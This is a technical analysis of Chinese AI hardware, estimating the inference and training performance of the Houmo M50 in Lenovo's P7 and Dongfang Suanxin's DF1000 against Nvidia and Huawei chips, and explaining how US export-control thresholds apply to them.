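The model was probably Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February. NVIDIA's *qwen / qwen3.5-122b-a10b* (2026) lists 122 billion weights, only 10 billion of them active. A sparse model like this contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. At four bits each, the active weights take up 5 gigabytes. That raises the M50's ceiling to 31 tokens a second, so sparsity explains most but not all of the difference.

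Stronger compression could explain the rest, but Lenovo doesn't seem to have used it. The P7 stores its weights in a mix of four and eight bits, according to ITBear科技资讯's *联想AI主机P7预览版个人专业级AI生产力中心* (2026). Reaching 50 tokens a second from the M50's memory alone would require an average below 2.5 bits per weight.

The P7's second processor, the P1 from the Chinese company CIX, supports up to 64 gigabytes of its own DRAM, as 快科技's *联想P7 AI主机1024开启预约* (2026) reports. The model is too big for the M50's 48 gigabytes, so some of the weights almost certainly sit in the P1's memory. If the P1 has the usual 128-bit connection, it adds about 102 gigabytes a second. Reading from both memories at once would give about 256 gigabytes a second and a ceiling of 51 tokens a second. The P7 could reach that ceiling only if both chips always finished at the same moment and wasted no bandwidth.

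Speculative decoding could help these chips generate text somewhat faster. A small add-on to the model guesses the next token, and the main model checks the guess while it works out the token after that. When the guess is right, one pass through the weights yields two tokens. Qwen3.5 includes such an add-on. *AMD AI MAX+395 跑 QWEN3.5-122B-A10B-MTP-Q4 实测* (dark-athena, 2026) reports that using it on a computer with an AMD chip raised the speed from 21.7 to 33.2 tokens a second, a gain of 53 per cent.

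The following table applies the formula to the likely explanations. It assumes exactly four bits per weight, so the real ceilings are somewhat lower.

| Model | Read per pass | Ceiling, M50's memory only | Ceiling, both memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 122 billion weights | 61 GB | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 10 billion active | 5 GB | 31 | 51 |
| The same, with a 53% gain from speculative decoding | 5 GB | 47 | 78 |
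| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 6 billion active | 3 GB | 51 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 3 billion active | 1.5 GB | 102 | 171 |

So the P7 could run the 122-billion-weight model at 50 tokens a second, but only by using both memories, speculative decoding and about 64 per cent of its theoretical bandwidth. Results from other computers suggest that this would be difficult. The AMD machine has the same total bandwidth as the P7's two memories, in a single pool that is easier to use, but it reached only 33 tokens a second. On an Apple M4 Pro, which has slightly more bandwidth, a version of the model compressed to fit in 48 gigabytes ran at 24.8 (oMLX's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-RAM-48GB*). An Apple M5 Max reached 60, according to oMLX's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B3.7bit-VL*, but its bandwidth is about 614 gigabytes a second.

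Lenovo may instead have measured the speed on a smaller model, such as Qwen3.6-35B, which it includes with the P7. Half the M50's theoretical bandwidth would be enough to run that model at 50 tokens a second.

Lenovo has since given a more useful range of 15 to 65 tokens a second, reported in 中金在线's *入选2026 WISE商业之王年度焦点产品 联想AI主机P7破解成本安全效率三大行业痛点* (2026). One would expect a range from a box that runs several models. The largest is now Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, a page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, lists 125 billion weights, 6 billion of them active. The model has another 51 billion in a table of short word sequences, but it looks up only a few rows for each token, so the table takes up space but uses little bandwidth.

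With this model, 50 tokens a second is quite believable. But the model can't explain Lenovo's original claim, which was made in May, because dark-athena was still describing Qwen3.7 as the newest generation in June. Alibaba's engineers have since reduced the active weights by two-fifths, while the M50's bandwidth has stayed the same.

Compression doesn't seem to have made the models much worse. Lenovo says its mixed format kept an average of 98.3 per cent of the full-precision score on four tests of tool use, reasoning, coding and searching long texts. Nvidia's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored within 2.5 points of the 8-bit version on all nine tests that Hugging Face lists, and beat it on five. Buyers will be able to check the P7's speed when it goes on sale in mid-December.

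### Why many users change the result

Data centres process many users' tokens together in a batch, so each pass through the weights yields a token for every user. With 20 users, the chip does 20 times as much arithmetic as with one, but reads the weights no more often. Once the batch is large enough, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and extra memory bandwidth stops helping.

At four bits, each weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition. Each byte read therefore requires four operations per user. Arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit when the number of users served at once exceeds a quarter of the chip's ratio of operations per second to bytes read per second.

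| Chip | BF16 speed (TFLOPS) | Operations per byte | Users at which arithmetic becomes the limit | Highest possible total (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 37 | 9 | 1,100 |
| DF1000 | 520 | 81 | 20 | 3,700 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 125 | 31 | 3,600 |
| H200 | 989 | 206 | 52 | 7,100 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 313 | 78 | 3,600 |

The totals are for the same 70-billion-weight model with short conversations. The Ascend figures assume that the chips are half as fast in BF16 as in the 8-bit format for which Epoch AI gives a speed. With one user, the DF1000 is a third faster than the H200, but with a hundred users the H200 is almost twice as fast.

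Sparse models gain less from small batches, because different users need different experts and the chip has to read more of the model. In oMLX's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, an Apple M3 Ultra went from 50.5 tokens a second with one user to 134.7 in total with four, a 2.7-fold gain. The M4 Pro's gain was only 1.5-fold. A small office that shares one box won't have enough users to keep nearly all the experts busy, as a data centre can.

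### Room for conversations

Batching also needs memory. In Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, each of the 80 layers stores 8 sets of keys and 8 sets of values for every token. Each set has 128 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes up 2.6 gigabytes. Because the chip has to read each user's cache separately, the ceiling becomes:

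total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ (weights + users × cache per user)

The next table allots 35 gigabytes of each chip's memory to the weights and the rest to such conversations. Dongfang Suanxin hasn't published the DF1000's capacity, so the table uses the earlier estimates of 26 and 80 gigabytes for one layer of DRAM and 160 for two dense layers.

| Chip | Memory | Conversations that fit | Tokens per second for each | Total |
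|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 40 | 34 | 1,370 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 23 | 42 | 970 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 41 | 28 | 1,150 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 35 | 13 | 440 |
| DF1000, low estimate | 26 GB | None | – | – |
| DF1000, middle estimate | 80 GB | 17 | 80 | 1,370 |
| DF1000, high estimate | 160 GB | 47 | 40 | 1,900 |

The H200's faster arithmetic matters much less in long conversations, because the chip spends most of its time reading caches. With 80 gigabytes of memory, the DF1000 would match the H200, but with 26 gigabytes it couldn't run the model on one card.

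A buyer could still link several cards and divide the model among them. Eight of the 26-gigabyte DF1000s would hold 66 conversations and generate at most about 16,000 tokens a second in total. Eight H200s would hold 417 conversations, but their maximum would be slightly lower, at about 14,000. Low capacity therefore does not necessarily rule out the design, but it would make speed depend heavily on the links between cards. To reach their maximum, the eight DF1000s would need to finish a pass through the model every 4 milliseconds and exchange results about 160 times during each pass. That leaves 25 microseconds for each exchange and the accompanying arithmetic, so network delays could easily halve the speed.

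Memory capacity is a bigger problem for larger models. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits, which would require four H200s or 20 of the smallest DF1000s, before counting the memory needed for conversations. Dongfang Suanxin sells a cabinet-scale system with 64 cards, which 快科技 lists at 33,000 TFLOPS. Even at the low estimate of memory per card, it would hold about 1.7 terabytes, enough for such a model. But customers would have to buy dozens of cards at a time and rely on the company's networking, an area where Nvidia and Huawei have far more experience.

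### Long prompts favour faster arithmetic

Before decode begins, the model must process the prompt. Lambda, an American cloud company, tests its servers with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, which reasonably approximates an assistant that reads documents or code. For the 70-billion-weight model, processing such a prompt takes about 1,150 trillion operations. The following table adds the time this takes at each chip's peak BF16 speed to the time for writing the answer at the totals given above.

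| Chip | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 31 |
| DF1000 with 80 GB | 2.2 s | 0.7 s | 20 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2.3 s | 0.9 s | 19 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2.3 s | 2.3 s | 13 |
| H20 | 7.7 s | 1.1 s | 7 |

On this work, a DF1000 would do about two-thirds as much as an H200. Doubling its memory would hardly change that, because it would spend three-quarters of its time processing prompts. The gap could be wider in practice, because the H200 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which many services use, and Dongfang Suanxin hasn't published an 8-bit speed. But a service that keeps the caches of prompts it has already read can skip much of the prompt processing. Agents often resend a long prompt with a few lines added, so caching would favour the DF1000.

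The H20 is poor at reading prompts, although its bandwidth made it popular for generating tokens. The M50 reads prompts surprisingly well for its size. It reaches 100 TFLOPS in its own 16-bit format, two-thirds of the H20's BF16 speed, with about a twenty-sixth of the bandwidth. Compute-in-memory also helps most with reading prompts. Going by its specifications, Houmo's card with four M50s would read prompts faster than an H20. But Houmo promotes its chips mainly for generating tokens, where they are weakest.

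Huawei assigns prompts to the 950PR and decode to the 950DT, and a DF1000 could take the 950DT's place. Three 950PRs could process prompts about as fast as one DF1000 could generate the responses, so the four chips together would handle about 78 requests a minute, compared with 59 if each worked alone. The network could easily carry the caches from the 950PRs to the DF1000. Getting two competing companies' software to work together would be harder.

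### Power and price

The company has not published the DF1000's power use or price, so nobody outside it can say whether the chip is more efficient than an H200. The figures it would need can still be worked out by comparison with the H200, which draws up to 700 watts and costs around $25,000.

| | To match the H200's arithmetic | To match the H200's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest power use for a DF1000 | 370 W | 930 W |
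| Highest price for a DF1000 | 13,000 dollars | 33,000 dollars |

The DF1000 would be more efficient than the H200 in every respect if it used less than 370 watts, and in none if it used more than 930. Both outcomes are possible, since the earlier estimates of its power use range from 260 to 1,250 watts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 both provide about 0.2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per dollar. The H200 provides almost the same, so a DF1000 would have to cost less than about 32,000 dollars to offer cheaper bandwidth than its rivals. That seems achievable if its parts are as cheap as Wei suggests.

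The fairest comparison for the M50 uses the same model and each device's maximum power. With the dense 70-billion-weight model, the 30-watt P7 could generate at most 4 to 7 tokens a second, depending on whether it can use both its memories, so each token would take 4 to 7 joules. An H200 with a single user would use roughly the same amount, about 5 joules per token. With 40 users, the H200 would use only half a joule per token, or perhaps one joule if the rest of the server and the cooling double its power use.

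At least with this model, local chips therefore use several times as much electricity per token as a busy data centre. The extra electricity costs so little that most owners won't care, but a country that moved all its inference to such devices would need more power to run it.

### Replacing a data-centre chip

Of the chips described so far, only the DF1000 and others like it have a realistic chance in the data centre. The M50 can hold the weights of the 70-billion-weight model and about four long conversations, and can generate at most 13 or 14 tokens a second in total. Matching one H200 would take about 100 M50s, each working alone. They would draw at least 1,000 watts and need 4.8 terabytes of DRAM, which would have cost about $14,000 even before the shortage. Splitting the model across many M50s would reduce the number needed, but would require much faster links than a PC plug-in card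 provides.

Judging by its published figures, the DF1000 should do between two-thirds and four-thirds as much inference as an H200, depending on prompt length and the number of users. It should match the H20 more easily, since it has 3.5 times the arithmetic speed and 1.6 times the bandwidth. It also has 60 per cent more bandwidth than the 950DT, Huawei's best chip for decode, and about the same arithmetic speed.

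All of this assumes that the DF1000 performs as advertised, has at least 80 gigabytes of memory or very good links, and has software that uses the hardware as efficiently as Nvidia's does. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the company has yet to deliver its first large cluster. If its software were only half as efficient as Nvidia's, the chip would do between a third and two-thirds as much work as an H200. Many Chinese buyers would probably still take it, because they can't get enough H200s. But even if each card could replace most of an H200, a thousand of them would not noticeably change China's total computing capacity.

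### Moving queries to local devices

Local devices can already do some of the work that people send to data centres. Lenovo's P7 has an "Auto" mode that runs a task on the device or in the cloud, depending on how difficult it is. AI云科技汇's *联想AI主机P7亮相WISE2026，天禧AI加持，本地跑千亿大模型，更省Token* (2026) describes the aim as moving a large share of everyday coding and creative work onto the device. The cloud option suggests that Lenovo doesn't expect the local model to be good enough for everything.

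How many accelerators this would save depends on how much people use the boxes. Lambda measured about 1,600 tokens a second from eight Nvidia H100s running Qwen3.5-122B for 32 users. That is about 50 tokens a second for each user, the speed Lenovo advertises for one box. At about 200 tokens a second, each H100 would generate about 17 million tokens a day.

If Lenovo and others sold a million boxes, and each generated 100,000 tokens a day that would otherwise have come from the cloud, the boxes would replace about 6,000 H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of the computing power Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If agents raised each box's output to a million tokens a day, the boxes would replace about 58,000 H100s, or nearly 7 per cent. The true figures would probably be lower, because a server with eight H100s can serve far more than 32 users. The boxes also aren't on sale yet, and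 selling a million would be a great success.

Wu Qiang predicts that 90 per cent of inference will happen locally. That could prove true if measured by the number of requests, but it is much less likely if measured by the amount of computation, because the largest models need more hardware than fits on a desk.

The chipmakers also do not control the supply of good models. dark-athena complained in June that Alibaba had stopped releasing its larger models, and that owners of big machines had to keep using an older generation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved that problem a few months later, but it could return if Alibaba changes its policy again.

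Local inference doesn't depend on compute-in-memory. Lenovo sells a laptop in China, under a separate model name, with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip and up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia says the chip can run models with up to 120 billion weights, according to 凤凰网科技's *联想携手英伟达发布新款AI PC，千亿参数模型可在笔记本本地运行* (2026). A mini-PC with an AMD chip and 192 gigabytes of memory runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at about 60 tokens a second, according to text from the manufacturer in 中关村在线's *极摩客EVO-X5 Pro用192GB统一内存，把320B大模型装进3.4升桌面小主机* (2026).

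A gaming laptop with Nvidia's RTX 5090 did even better in a promotional test, reaching 145.7 tokens a second with a more heavily compressed version of the same model (中关村在线's *未来人类X98｜125B本地部署实测，跑通只是开始* (2026)). Its graphics memory was too small for the whole model, so the software kept the most frequently used experts there and left the others in ordinary DRAM. These machines are larger and draw much more power than the P7. Houmo's advantages are size, silence, battery life and a Chinese brand, which are good reasons to buy an M50 but have little to do with replacing controlled chips.

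Even the P7 may depend on foreign factories. Lenovo advertises its two chips as domestic, but one of them, CIX's P1, is made on a 6nm process. TSMC offers a process with that name and SMIC does not, so the P1 probably comes from Taiwan.

### Work that never needed an accelerator

Witinmem's and Flash Billion's speech chips are the best-selling compute-in-memory products, but they have almost no effect on demand for accelerators. Each Flash Billion chip performs 30 billion operations a second, so the million that the company had shipped could together do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 15 H200s, and most of them are waiting for speech input at any given moment.

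Hearing aids and wake-word detectors need to process sound on the device, not in a data centre. A hearing aid has to remove noise within a few milliseconds, which is too short to send the sound to a data centre and back. A wake-word detector that streamed every sound to the cloud would drain the battery and raise privacy concerns. The compute-in-memory chips used for these tasks replace other small chips, such as signal processors and microcontrollers, which Chinese companies can buy freely or make on mature processes.

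## Whether these chips could train large models

Even if the DF1000 could do most of an H200's work in running models, Chinese companies might still need foreign chips to train them. Training repeatedly updates all of a model's weights, which stay fixed when the model runs.

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its prediction of each next token with the real one. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and relative size of the change that would reduce the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. A large run can repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. Each token requires about two operations per weight going forward and four going back, so training a dense model takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations in total.

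Training needs higher precision than inference because it adjusts the weights by tiny amounts. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a weight of 1 should grow by 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, and a thousand such changes would have no effect. Engineers therefore do most of the multiplication in BF16 but usually keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format.

That copy is one reason training takes so much memory. The BF16 weights and gradients take two bytes each, and the 32-bit copy takes four. Adam, a common method for choosing the size of each change, keeps two running averages of four bytes each. This adds up to 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for running a model compressed to four bits. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 1.1 terabytes instead of 35 gigabytes. The chips must also store activations, the results of each layer, until the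 backward pass needs them. Engineers can discard some and recalculate them later, but this requires extra arithmetic.

Training a large model on a single chip would take too long, so developers divide the model and the training text among thousands of chips. The chips exchange results at every step and have to wait for the slowest one.

### Why flash and edge chips drop out

Flash arrays meet almost none of the requirements for training large models. Manufacturers typically rate NOR flash for around 100,000 rewrites, so a long training run could wear out the cells before it finished. Each rewrite is also slow, and analog errors as large as those in Flash Billion's array would mask most of the adjustments made during training. Dongfang Suanxin makes the same criticism of analog designs, according to 爱集微, and recommends its own digital arithmetic, which handles 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point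 numbers. As a competitor, it has an interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair. Tsinghua's resistive-memory chip did learn on the chip itself, but it adjusted a small model, which is very different from training a large one.

Digital SRAM arrays don't have these problems. Wei Shaojun's group at Tsinghua designed one for cloud computing, called ReDCIM, before Dongfang Suanxin existed. But an edge chip such as Houmo's M50 is still impractical for training large models because of its limited memory and its connections to other chips. At 16 bytes per weight, its maximum of 48 gigabytes would hold a model with 3 billion weights, with no room for activations. Larger models would have to be spread over many M50s, which communicate through ordinary PC slots. An owner might one day use such a chip to adapt a small model to personal documents.

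The remaining option is an ordinary digital processor with bonded DRAM. DRAM tolerates constant rewriting, and the DF1000 computes in BF16 and has fast links to other chips. But stacking helps training less than it helps decode, because training does more arithmetic with each weight it fetches. Wei told 中国电子报 (2026) that the software-defined design was the most important reason for the chip's performance, and that near-memory computing mainly solved the bandwidth problem.

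Bandwidth matters more in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating the answers is decode work, so a DF1000 with enough memory could compete with an H200 at that step. A Chinese developer might use DF1000s to generate the answers and faster chips to update the weights.

### Dongfang Suanxin's training systems

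The company presents the DF1000 as a training chip that can also run models, though press accounts differ on whether it intends the chip for training at all. The launch material reported by 快科技 covers both training and inference, and Guo Wei, the company's vice-president, described the first cluster it delivered as a training cluster. China Daily writes that the company plans next-generation chips for training, which implies that the current one is for something else, but the same article quotes Wei as saying that "our current chips focus on the training level". The reporter probably misunderstood Wei, who expects the next generation to tape out by the end of 2026.

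The company sells the chip in systems of increasing size:

| System | DF1000 cards | Peak BF16 speed (PFLOPS) | Equivalent in H100s, by peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QY100 server | 8 | 4.2 | 4 |
| TY64 node | 64 | 33 | 34 |
| HS128 cluster | 128 | 67 | 67 |
| Cluster due by the end of 2026 | About 1,000 | 520 | 530 |

The TY64's advertised 33 PFLOPS (33,000 TFLOPS) is 64 times the peak speed of one card, so it doesn't account for time the cards spend waiting for each other. Besides the compiler, the software includes a framework that divides training among cards and a communication library that combines their results.

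Guo told NetEase in October that the 128-card cluster was doing real training work for a customer, and that its accuracy met commercial requirements. The company deals with cloud providers, which rent the computing power to other businesses. It has not named the customer or any model fully trained on DF1000s. Adapting Step 130B to the chip was a necessary start, but much more work is needed to produce a finished model.

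If the cluster's cards reached a third of their peak speed, the 72-hour run performed about 6 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a dense model with 130 billion weights on 7 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per weight, or 2.6 trillion for a model this size, which would take the same cluster almost three years. The thousand-card cluster could do it in about four and a half months, so it would be the company's first system able to train a fairly large model from scratch.

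There is more public evidence of training on other Chinese chips. A Shenzhen institute and its partners, including Huawei, updated all 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro using about a thousand Ascend 910Cs (快科技). This was post-training, which refines a finished model, and at 27 seconds per step the 1,500 steps amount to only about 11 hours of computing. But the team named the model and published its results. 杨 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二；国产GPU首次全栈支撑世界模型原生训练｜数智早参*, reports that a Peking University group trained EvoPhys-World, a model that generates simulated worlds, entirely on GPUs from Moore Threads. The model ranked first on a public Stanford leaderboard in June. Both results include details that outsiders can check, but neither proves that the chips used could train a leading language model from scratch.

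### How long a large run would take

Suppose a company had 10,000 DF1000s and kept them at a third of their peak speed. The Ascend team reached 34.9 per cent, so this is a reasonable assumption for a Chinese chip with good software. The cluster would perform

10,000 × 520 × 10¹² × ⅓ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Dividing the size of the training run by this speed gives the time it would take:

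| Size of training run | 10,000 DF1000s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 67 days | 35 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 668 days | 351 days |

The DF1000s take about 1.9 times as long. They would have to run at 63 per cent of their peak to match the H100s. Their high bandwidth should help a little, since memory speed limits some parts of training, but 63 per cent would be exceptional. The gap could also be wider than the table shows, because some developers now train partly in 8-bit formats, for which the DF1000 has no published speed.

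The calculation assumes that nothing breaks. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 2,100 days of work by a single card. At that rate, a 128-card cluster would average more than two weeks between interruptions and have an over 80 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without one. Even if DF1000s failed five times as often as H100s, the chance would still be about 40 per cent. The company's 72-hour test is therefore weak evidence of reliability at scale. A cluster of 10,000 cards would stop about five times a day at Meta's rate and about once an hour at five times that rate, and each time it would have to go back to its last saved state. Guo says that the software recovers from most faults automatically, which would help a great deal if it also works on a cluster 80 times as large.

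Communication also takes up a larger share of each training step as the cluster grows. For a dense model with 130 billion weights that processes 4 million tokens per step, the 128-card cluster would need about 140 seconds of arithmetic per step, while 10,000 cards would need only 1.8. Suppose each 64-card node works on its own copy of the model, and each card has a network connection of 50 gigabytes a second to the other nodes, which is typical of H100 clusters. Combining the gradients would then take about 0.08 seconds with two nodes and 0.16 with 156. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the step on the small cluster but 9 per cent on the large one, unless the cards can exchange gradients while they calculate. Dongfang Suanxin has put a separate communication processor on the chip for this purpose, according to 爱集微. The advertised 900 gigabytes a second applies only to links between cards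 in the same node.

Large nodes reduce the problem, but 郑 (2026) explains in *WAIC观察｜模型奔着5万亿参数去了，国产算力在“光电”之间抢跑* that electrical links lose too much signal beyond about three metres, which limits a node to 128 cards. Larger ones need optical links. Dong Longfei of Moore Threads told 郑 that a cluster of 10,000 cards can manage without such nodes, but one of 100,000 cannot. Dong also warned that one broken card could halt a node worth over 100 million yuan.

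Whether the DF1000 could train large models depends partly on its memory capacity, which is unpublished. The largest open model in July, from the Chinese developer Kimi, had 2.8 trillion weights. Training it would take about 45 terabytes of memory, not counting activations. That is roughly the memory of 320 H200s, or of 560 DF1000s if each has 80 gigabytes and 1,700 if each has 26. The more cards share one copy of the model, the more often they have to exchange results. NetEase describes the chip as having several layers of memory on top of the logic, which makes the 26-gigabyte estimate less likely.

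### The software objection and the reply

Računalniške novice, a Slovenian technology magazine, argues that the maturity of Dongfang Suanxin's software, the stability of its drivers and the efficiency of many cards working together will be a bigger challenge than the chip itself. All three matter more in training than in inference. An inference service can restart one faulty server while the others continue, but a fault in one card can stop an entire training run. Small numerical errors can also accumulate for weeks before anyone notices that the model has stopped improving.

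The developers reply that they designed the chip, compiler and cluster together from the start. Chinese chipmakers usually finish the chip before handing it to a software team, which Guo's company says can add one to two years. Because one company makes everything, the software should also carry over to the DF2000. Wei adds that AI algorithms change significantly every two or three months, which is too fast for a specialised chip but not for a reconfigurable one. Electronics For You's *AI Chip Targets High-End Accelerators* reports that the software also lets programmers add their own operations.

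This is a sensible way to organise the work, and the first cluster arrived quickly, but there is little published evidence for the software itself. The company reports that the chip passed all 11 of its tests of BF16 operations, but a language model needs a few dozen operations and researchers keep inventing more. The company has about 550 employees to write and maintain everything, and Guo admitted that every department was complaining about the workload. Even with Huawei's help, the Shenzhen team needed a month to get DeepSeek-V4-Pro training properly on Ascend chips, which far more engineers know how to use.

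The most useful figure would be the share of its peak speed that the 128-card cluster reached. If that share was 15 per cent instead of a third, the 67 days in the example would become 148.

### How much computing a leading model needs

Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company would need about 67,000 DF1000s to finish 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or some 6,000 wafers each of logic and DRAM under the earlier yield assumptions. If a Claude model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 20,000 cards would be enough. Anthropic's figure presumably leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that came before each model.

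Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold annually. If that continued, matching a model that takes 67,000 DF1000s to train today would take about 11,000 in a year and fewer than 2,000 in two. Even slow Chinese chips that arrived late could then train a model as good as today's best.

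But a Chinese developer may not match the efficiency of Anthropic, which doesn't publish all its methods. A company without them might need several times as many operations for the same result. Finding better methods also takes computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas. American companies would meanwhile apply each improvement to much larger clusters. Algorithmic progress therefore makes it easier to train a model of any given ability on DF1000s, but does much less to help their owners catch up with American companies.

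They would also compete with existing Chinese clusters. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards at the end of 2025, according to government figures that 杨 reports, though many presumably use foreign chips. In August 2026 the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards entered service (一财网's *AI进化速递丨首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026)). Even if its cards were no faster than DF1000s, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 67 days at the same utilisation, whereas Dongfang Suanxin's thousand-card cluster would need 18 years.

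## How the US thresholds measure these chips

US export law defines a restricted AI chip by a few numbers, mainly its peak arithmetic speed. The DF1000 meets that definition and Houmo's M50 does not. Dongfang Suanxin can still make the DF1000 in China and sell it to Chinese data centres, because the thresholds govern exports and manufacture abroad. They begin to affect a Chinese startup when it seeks a foreign factory, customer or bank.

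### How an export rule reaches a Chinese chip

The thresholds directly affect companies outside China. Nvidia needs a licence to send China a chip above the thresholds, and so does TSMC if it makes one for a Chinese designer. Under the foundry rule, TSMC judges such orders mainly by process node and transistor count.

The indirect effect depends on the reach of US law, which covers a chip made anywhere in the world if the designer used certain American software or the factory used equipment based on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains why almost any fast Chinese chip has probably reached the market in violation of the rules. The designer needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, even if both are in the same city, and the factory needed another to send back the finished chips.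 Involving certain blacklisted companies, such as Huawei, would also have required a licence. Chinese firms presumably hold none of these licences, so the bureau presumes a violation.

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone from buying, using, financing, transporting or servicing an item they know is connected with a violation. The BIS guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. The presumption applies to every chip above the thresholds from a company headquartered in China, so it has applied to the DF1000 since its launch.

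In its newsletter *Trade Compliance Flash*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier interprets the guidance as covering conduct both inside and outside the United States, and adds that foreign companies that train AI models on Huawei's chips may risk being blacklisted themselves. BIS can do little about a Shanghai data centre that buys only Chinese goods, but it has far more power over a Malaysian cloud company that also needs Nvidia's chips, or a bank that handles dollars. The guidance could therefore keep Dongfang Suanxin, which has no foreign customers yet, from winning any.

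BIS advises buyers to ask their supplier whether licences exist for both transfers. Even chips from a Chinese factory are probably subject to US law if the factory etches its wafers with American equipment. Dongfang Suanxin might reply that it needed no licences because its whole supply chain is domestic, as TrendForce reports. That would be a good defence if "domestic" included the design software and the factory equipment.

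Under an exception in the guidance, BIS will not act against anyone who obtains such a chip only to analyse it. A laboratory outside China could therefore buy a DF1000 and measure its memory capacity and power use, which the company left out of its launch figures.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The thresholds are in ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US control list. In the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, total processing performance (TPP) is

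TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip could theoretically perform each second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the datasheet. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. The calculation excludes any extra speed from skipping zeros.

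Multiplying by the bit length makes results in different number formats comparable. The H200 reaches 989 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 in both cases.

The second measure is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The performance density threshold covers small, fast chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. The area used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which factories generally use at 16/14nm and below.

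| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These limits are meant for data-centre chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. Some other chips qualify for a licence exception, including gaming chips above 4,800 and data-centre chips in the lower tier. To use the exception for exports to China, an exporter has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait up to 25 days, and BIS may still require a licence application (BIS, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2023).

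In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the licence requirements and the presumption for contract chipmakers. The summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) mentions no change to the two formulas.

| Chip | Speed used | TPP | Counted area (mm²) | Performance density | Position as a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
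| DF1000 | 520 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 8,320 | About 3,200, estimated | 2.6 | Upper tier, on TPP alone |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every threshold |
| Houmo M50 | 160 TOPS, 8-bit | 1,280 | Unpublished | Unknown | Below every threshold |
| Witinmem WTM2101 | 0.03 TOPS, 8-bit, assumed | 0.24 | None, because 40nm is planar | Undefined | Below every threshold |

The DF1000's TPP is 73 per cent above the limit of 4,800, so no plausible error in its published speed would take it out of the upper tier. The Witinmem figure assumes the chip is as fast as Flash Billion's speech chip. Even if the Witinmem chip were a hundred times faster, its TPP would be only 24.

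Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both lower-tier tests. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, the threshold for the broader test. The other test starts at a performance density of 3.2, and a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can stay below that only if its die is larger than about 750 square millimetres. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H200, with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled but still counted in the die area, which helps keep its performance density below 3.2.

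### What "bFP16" means for the M50

If the M50's 100 TOPS in bFP16 count as 16-bit arithmetic, its TPP is exactly 1,600, and the thresholds begin at "1600 or more".

The name almost certainly stands for block floating point, in which a group of numbers shares one scale. The chip could store 3, 1.25 and 0.09375 as the whole numbers 96, 40 and 3, with a shared scale of 1/32. It can then multiply whole numbers, which an SRAM array does well, and apply the scale at the end. BF16 has a similar name but is a different format, in which each number has its own scale, called an exponent.

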